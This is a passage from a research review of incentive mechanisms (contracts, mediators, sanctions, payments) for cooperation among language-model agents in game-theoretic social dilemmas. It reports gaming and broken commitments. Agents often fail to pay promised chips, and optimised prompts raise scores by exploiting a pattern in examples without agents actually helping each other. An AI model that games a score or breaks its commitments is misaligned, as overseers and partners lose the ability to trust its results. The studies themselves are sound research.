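The software in *CoopEval* enforces the contracts, whereas *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) only describes its mechanisms to the models. A language model wrote the benchmark's 1,535 short scenarios from a repository of AI risks, and each has the structure of a two-player game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision.

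They then added text to the scenarios that described one of five mechanisms:

- non-binding messages between the players
- a binding contract that fixes what they will do
- a contract with penalties for breaking it
- payments that depend on the players' actions
- a trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each player.

Without a mechanism, the six models tested chose the option with the highest total payoff 62% of the time. The mediator raised this rate by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by 3, the smallest gain of the five mechanisms.

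Contracts ranked last here and first in *CoopEval*, but the two studies define contracts differently. In *CoopEval*, the players write contracts that change the payoff of each action. In Cobben and colleagues' version, a contract names the actions to take, and a separate mechanism covers payments. The two rankings therefore do not contradict each other.

In Chicken, where cooperating means swerving out of the other player's way, models often went straight when the text assured them that the other player would swerve. Both models received this assurance, so crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Enforcing the agreements in software would have prevented this. Cleanup often resembles Chicken, so an unenforced promise to clean could encourage others to leave the river.

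The mediator's large gain may not come from incentives alone, because a recommendation also reveals what the researchers want the model to do. The researchers used four styles of wording, and the heavily moral one could have had a similar effect.

The story around a game also affects how much defection is left for a mechanism to reduce. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative option 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Given only the payoffs of the same games, most models defected, and on average they chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. An incentive that seems unnecessary when a game is presented as a story about arms control may therefore be essential when models see only the payoffs.

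### Rewards and punishments in a public goods game

Agents can also hand out incentives themselves after seeing what others did, as LIO agents do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models this option. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose a group with sanctions or a group without them, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split them equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, agents could then spend up to 20 more tokens. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 away.

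If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets only 4.6 of them back, so free-riding saves it 15.4. One punishment from each of the other six agents takes away 18, which makes free-riding unprofitable. For rewards to have the same effect, each contributor must receive 16 tokens. Rewards transfer tokens between agents, while each punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target.

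| Players | Tokens contributed | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | nearly 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

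Llama contributed as much as people did but almost never punished, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini mostly free-rode, while o3-mini with medium reasoning contributed a fixed, moderate amount. With high reasoning, o3-mini contributed more but earned less than the 40 tokens that everyone gets if nobody contributes or punishes. Punishment is the only part of the game that destroys tokens, so it must have destroyed more tokens than cooperation created. This result comes from a single run.

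The experiment does not show how much the sanctions themselves helped. Agents chose their own group, and models inclined to contribute may also have been inclined to join the group with sanctions. Assigning some groups to sanctions and others to none would avoid this problem.

*CoopEval* later complicated the finding about reasoning, because newer models without reasoning also defected. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal, while *CoopEval* told them to maximise their own points. That instruction alone might remove most of the difference between models with and without reasoning.

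### How precisely models respond to an incentive

Calculations of the necessary bonus assume that an agent changes its behaviour once the incentive outweighs the temptation. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this assumption directly. An agent can answer a question for a private reward of 0.35, or pay a price $k$ to uncover a hidden danger to its partner. In the controlled version, the partner follows a script, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if the agent uncovers the danger. The agent receives a share $\alpha$ of that reward, so helping pays if

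$$\alpha > 0.35 + k.$$

Malenfant varied the price and the agent's share of the team's reward over 3,015 decisions per model. At a price of 0.10, for example, an agent that cares only about its own points should help when its share is more than 45%. Three models switched between helping and not helping close to the predicted threshold.

| Share of decisions to help | Share 0.05 too small | Exactly at the threshold | Share 0.05 above it |
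|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |

Simple arithmetic about payoffs predicted the necessary incentive very well for GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra, but not for Fable 5. Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly but still helped in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, so paying it to help would waste almost all of the money. Some of its written explanations acknowledged the lower payoff and put the partner's safety first.

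Fable 5 behaved very differently in the full game, where its partner was another language model instead of a script. It uncovered the danger in 56% of cases when doing so was free, in 6% at a price of 0.15, and never at 0.40. It therefore seemed very sensitive to incentives in the full game, although it had seemed indifferent to them with the scripted partner. A necessary bonus measured in a simplified task may be wrong even for the full version.

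Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the prompts to raise agents' scores. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22% to 100%, but its agents almost entirely stopped paying to uncover dangers. The rewritten prompts relied on a pattern in the training examples, where the option that looked most valuable was always the dangerous one. Because the score rewarded safe outcomes, agents could use this pattern to succeed without helping each other. When Malenfant changed the pattern in two further tests, success fell to 12.5% and 0%.

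### Contracts on a small board

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts in a game where two players cross a 4×4 board to reach a goal worth 20 points. Each square costs a chip of its own colour. One player has red chips and the other has blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to pay for a partner's later move, but nothing forces them to keep the promise. On average, 32% of promised payments were not made, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

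The players could also negotiate a contract before moving. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payers, and the game transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and 46% with an ordinary-language contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two. Agents with ordinary-language contracts then made fewer extra deals, and usually said that the contract made further deals unnecessary. An incomplete contract can thus replace cooperation that would have happened without it.

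On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's, so a capable agent in the stronger position would have little reason to sign. Most models played each board only once per contract type. Some of the models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1, and newer agents might bargain better.

### What a payoff table leaves out

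A contract for Cleanup would be harder to write than any of these. In a payoff table, cooperation is a labelled action and the software records who took it, but a Cleanup contract has to define what counts as cleaning. If it rewards each shot of the cleaning beam, it has the same loophole as the LIO incentive function that came to reward misses. Rewarding each cleared cell requires someone to keep count, and an agent in the orchard may not be able to see the river.

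Full cooperation is also the best outcome in all four of *CoopEval*'s games. In Cleanup some agents have to harvest, so a group must agree on who cleans and when, and change the arrangement as the river changes. Guo and colleagues' language-model teams could not talk to each other, so they could not have negotiated such a contract.

Another difference is that a payment in a one-shot game settles immediately, whereas the benefits of cleaning come many steps later. In Harvest, a fine imposed after a patch is gone compensates the other agents but does not bring the apples back, so the fine can preserve the patch only if agents expect it before they take the last apple.

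### The missing transfer test

To test transfer directly, researchers would train a mechanism such as IQ-Flow on small networks, freeze it, and apply it to language-model agents in the same game. No such test seems to have been published, and neither does any study that adds a learned or fixed incentive for language-model agents in Cleanup, Harvest or Escape Room. The evidence for this is indirect. *CoopEval* left sequential social dilemmas for future work, and Willis and colleagues called finding out which mechanisms carry over to language-model populations a natural next step. Two papers on contracts, from 2023 and 2024, may be partial exceptions, since *CoopEval* mentions sequential dilemmas in connection with them. Wyse and colleagues describe the 2023 paper as an experiment in Minecraft.

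Some versions of Cleanup have a built-in fixed sanction, the fining beam. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), programs written by a language model can fire this beam. Measuring the sanction's effect would require running the same experiment without the beam.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) comes closest to testing a learned designer for language-model agents. Its designer is a language model fine-tuned for the job. It reads both players' private information, adds statements to their prompts, and sets how many rounds they can talk for, but it cannot change the payoffs. In Chicken, the players did not settle who would swerve when they could only talk, but they did when the designer's changes were added. The changes also worked when the researchers paired players from separate training runs. This is a small test of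 a frozen mechanism on new players, although they all came from the same underlying model. In *LLM Economist* (2025), an economic simulation, the planner and the workers are also language models that reason in words.

Researchers transferring a mechanism from small networks would also have to decide how to deliver the incentive. A small network learns from a bonus automatically, but a language model has to read about it, either in a rule before the game or in its score afterwards. An agent that reads the rule can respond on the first step, while one that sees only its score must infer what earned the points. Testing both, along with a prompt that describes the desired behaviour but offers no bonus, would separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of being told what to do.
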